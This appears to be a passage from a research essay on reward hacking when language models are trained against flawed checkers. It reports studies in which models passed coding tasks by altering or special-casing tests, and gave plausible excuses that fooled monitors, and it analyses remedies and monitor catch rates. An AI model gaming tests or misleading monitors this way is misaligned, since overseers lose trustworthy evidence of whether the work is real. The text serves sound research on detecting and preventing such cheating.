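*LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (Helff, Delfosse and colleagues, 2026) compared a weak and a strict checker on puzzles in which the model must find a rule that separates two groups of trains. The weak checker only tests whether the proposed rule labels the given trains correctly, so a list of the trains and their labels passes. The strict checker renames the trains first, so the list fails but a real rule still works.

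In one experiment, two copies of the same model were trained, one with a weak checker and the other with a strict one. In the run with the weak checker, a gap between the two checkers' scores appeared midway through training and kept growing. In the run with the strict checker, the gap stayed near zero. The runs differed only in which checker gave the reward, so this is good evidence that the reward caused the shortcut.

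Helff and colleagues counted 40 shortcuts by finished models on the ten easier levels of the puzzles and 458 on the ten harder ones. More reasoning also led to more shortcuts. GPT-5-mini took none at low effort, 32 at medium and 84 at high.

In *When Confidence Rises Too Early* (2026), Helff and colleagues report that models trained with GRPO on flawed data or with a flawed checker earned more reward than models trained without the flaws, but lost reasoning ability. The paper also cites 2025 reports by Baker and colleagues at OpenAI and MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic. These describe reward hacking in larger training runs, including models that passed programming tasks by interfering with the tests.

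### Tasks with no honest solution

If a task has no correct solution, p is zero and every pass is false. Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) used this in *ImpossibleBench* to measure cheating without judging each answer. They took 349 software repair tasks from SWE-bench and 103 programming problems from LiveCodeBench, then altered the tests to contradict the written instructions. They changed a single expected result in one version and added a test that conflicted with an existing one in the other.

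Eight models available in 2025 attempted these tasks, with instructions to follow the written specification and to stop if the tests were wrong. On the repair tasks, GPT-5 passed 76% when one expected result had been changed and 54% when the tests conflicted. On the LiveCodeBench problems with one changed result, it passed only 2.9%. The models passed by altering the tests or by writing code that handled the tests as special cases.

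These figures aren't directly comparable to e, because a run could include up to ten submissions, with feedback after each failure. Averaged over the models, allowing several submissions with feedback raised the pass rate on the original repair tasks from 80% to 83%, but it also raised the pass rate on the impossible versions from 33% to 38%.

On the LiveCodeBench problems with conflicting tests, GPT-5's rate fell from 92% with the loosest prompt to 1% with the strictest. On the conflicting repair tasks, letting GPT-5 flag a task for human attention cut its rate from 54% to 9%. So e depends on the prompt as well as the model and the checker.

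Zhong and colleagues found more cheating on tasks that had been easier in their original form, while Helff and colleagues found more on harder puzzles. Tricking the checker may take some understanding of the task, so e can fall as tasks get harder. The share of passes that are false still rises if p falls faster than e.

Neither benchmark result shows what happens during training, because the models had already finished training. Most passes on an impossible task would also be useless as training rewards, although they do no harm in a test.

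### How the remedies change the ratio

Every remedy for rare success changes p, e or both. Most studies measure only the first.

| Remedy | Effect on p | Effect on e | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easier problems | Rises if the skills transfer | Unknown, but easier formats can allow more lucky guesses | Studies have tested the rise in p; a lower false share is inference |
| Guided starts | Rises while the help is there | Unknown, but revealing hints allow copying | Same |
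| Wide exploration | Can rise | Can rise | Searches have found glitches; the ratio is untested |
| Replay of stored passes | Rises if the stored pass is correct | Rises if it is false | Replay has sped up learning; replay of a known false pass is untested |

If a guided start raises the chance of a correct solution, p, to 0.1 while the false-pass rate, e, stays at 0.001, the share of passes that are false drops from 99% to 1%. The learner then practises mostly correct solutions. If what it learns carries over to the problem without guidance, correct solutions will have an early advantage there too over attempts that fool the checker. If nothing carries over, 99% of passes on the unguided problem will still be false.

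Making a problem easier can also backfire, as the lucky guesses on Cog-DRIFT's four-choice questions showed.

A search that tries many unusual actions may find a flaw in the checker before it finds a solution. Archive searches have already found glitches, for example in Montezuma's Revenge.

Replay can increase the harm from a false pass. At e = 0.001, about one in 63 groups of 16 attempts contains a new false pass. If the program stores the first one and adds it to the group whenever the problem comes up, the learner trains on it every time.

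In hindsight relabeling, if a model writes the new goal and judges whether the attempt meets it, the model's mistakes become false passes. Xu and colleagues' test with swapped instructions shows how much these mistakes can matter.

Objectives such as log p that give more weight to rare successes treat true and false successes alike. They put the most weight on problems where attempts seldom pass, which is also where the largest share of passes are false. No experiment seems to have measured the effect.

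### Checking the passes

Suppose an attempt is correct with probability p = 0.00001, and the checker passes a wrong attempt with probability e = 0.001. An extra check would then have to catch 99% of false passes to bring them down to half of all passes. Zhong and colleagues tested language models as monitors, which caught 86% to 89% of cheating attempts on the LiveCodeBench problems but only 42% to 65% on the repair tasks, where some models gave plausible excuses for their changes. If a monitor caught 60% of false passes, 97.6% of the remaining passes would still be false.

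A second checker helps most if it makes different mistakes. If it independently accepts 1% of wrong answers, the share of passes that are false falls to one half. If it accepts half the wrong answers that the first checker accepted, the share is still 98%. Iyengar found that about a third of wrong answers on MATH-500 were accepted by at least six of eight language-model judges, so adding another judge of the same kind may achieve little. A majority vote can even make passes less reliable, if it raises the acceptance rate of wrong answers by a larger factor than that of correct ones. This happened with real judges on MATH-500 but not on GPQA. Renaming the objects, as Helff and colleagues do, is more promising because it targets what the first checker fails to test.

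The second checker only examines passes, so it can be slow. At a pass rate of about 0.1%, a check that takes as much computation as 100 attempts adds only about 10% to the total. That share grows as passes become more common. The check must also reject very few correct answers, because after a true pass is lost, the next one takes another 100,000 attempts on average.

Held-out tests, which the learner never sees, catch programs written to fit the visible tests. Hiding the tests cut passes on the impossible repair tasks to nearly zero but also lowered scores on the original tasks. Letting the models read the tests but not change them preserved honest performance, but stopped only some of the cheating. A trainer should also keep some tests out of the reward, because a learner can adapt even to hidden tests if it is rewarded for passing them.

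A few impossible tasks in the training set could help detect false passes, provided that passing them earns no reward. If e is 0.001 on those tasks, 3,000 attempts have a 95% chance of producing at least one false pass. This use is a suggestion that Zhong and colleagues did not test, and it would miss any trick that works only on the real tasks.

People can review the first passes themselves. If each review takes five minutes, finding one correct pass takes about 101 reviews, or more than eight hours. Finding a common flaw takes far less time, because most of the early passes will have it. If 30 randomly chosen passes are all correct, the 95% upper bound on the share of false passes at that point is about 10%. The reviews should happen before the learner updates on a pass or the program stores the attempt for replay, because a single false pass can make the next one many times more likely.

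Another option is to use a perfect checker occasionally. Egashira and colleagues used one every tenth step, which largely prevented the plateaus but only slowed the collapses. Using it every second step also prevented the collapses. The models usually kept the trick but learned to combine it with correct reasoning.

That remedy probably depends on having some correct attempts. If a group consists entirely of false passes, a perfect checker fails them all, so GRPO makes no update. The learner keeps its habit, and the next flawed step can strengthen it. Scoring a detected false pass below an ordinary failure would restore a difference in scores within groups that contain both, but it could also teach the learner to hide the trick. It is safer to repair the checker, delete the stored false passes and return to a copy of the policy saved before the first one.
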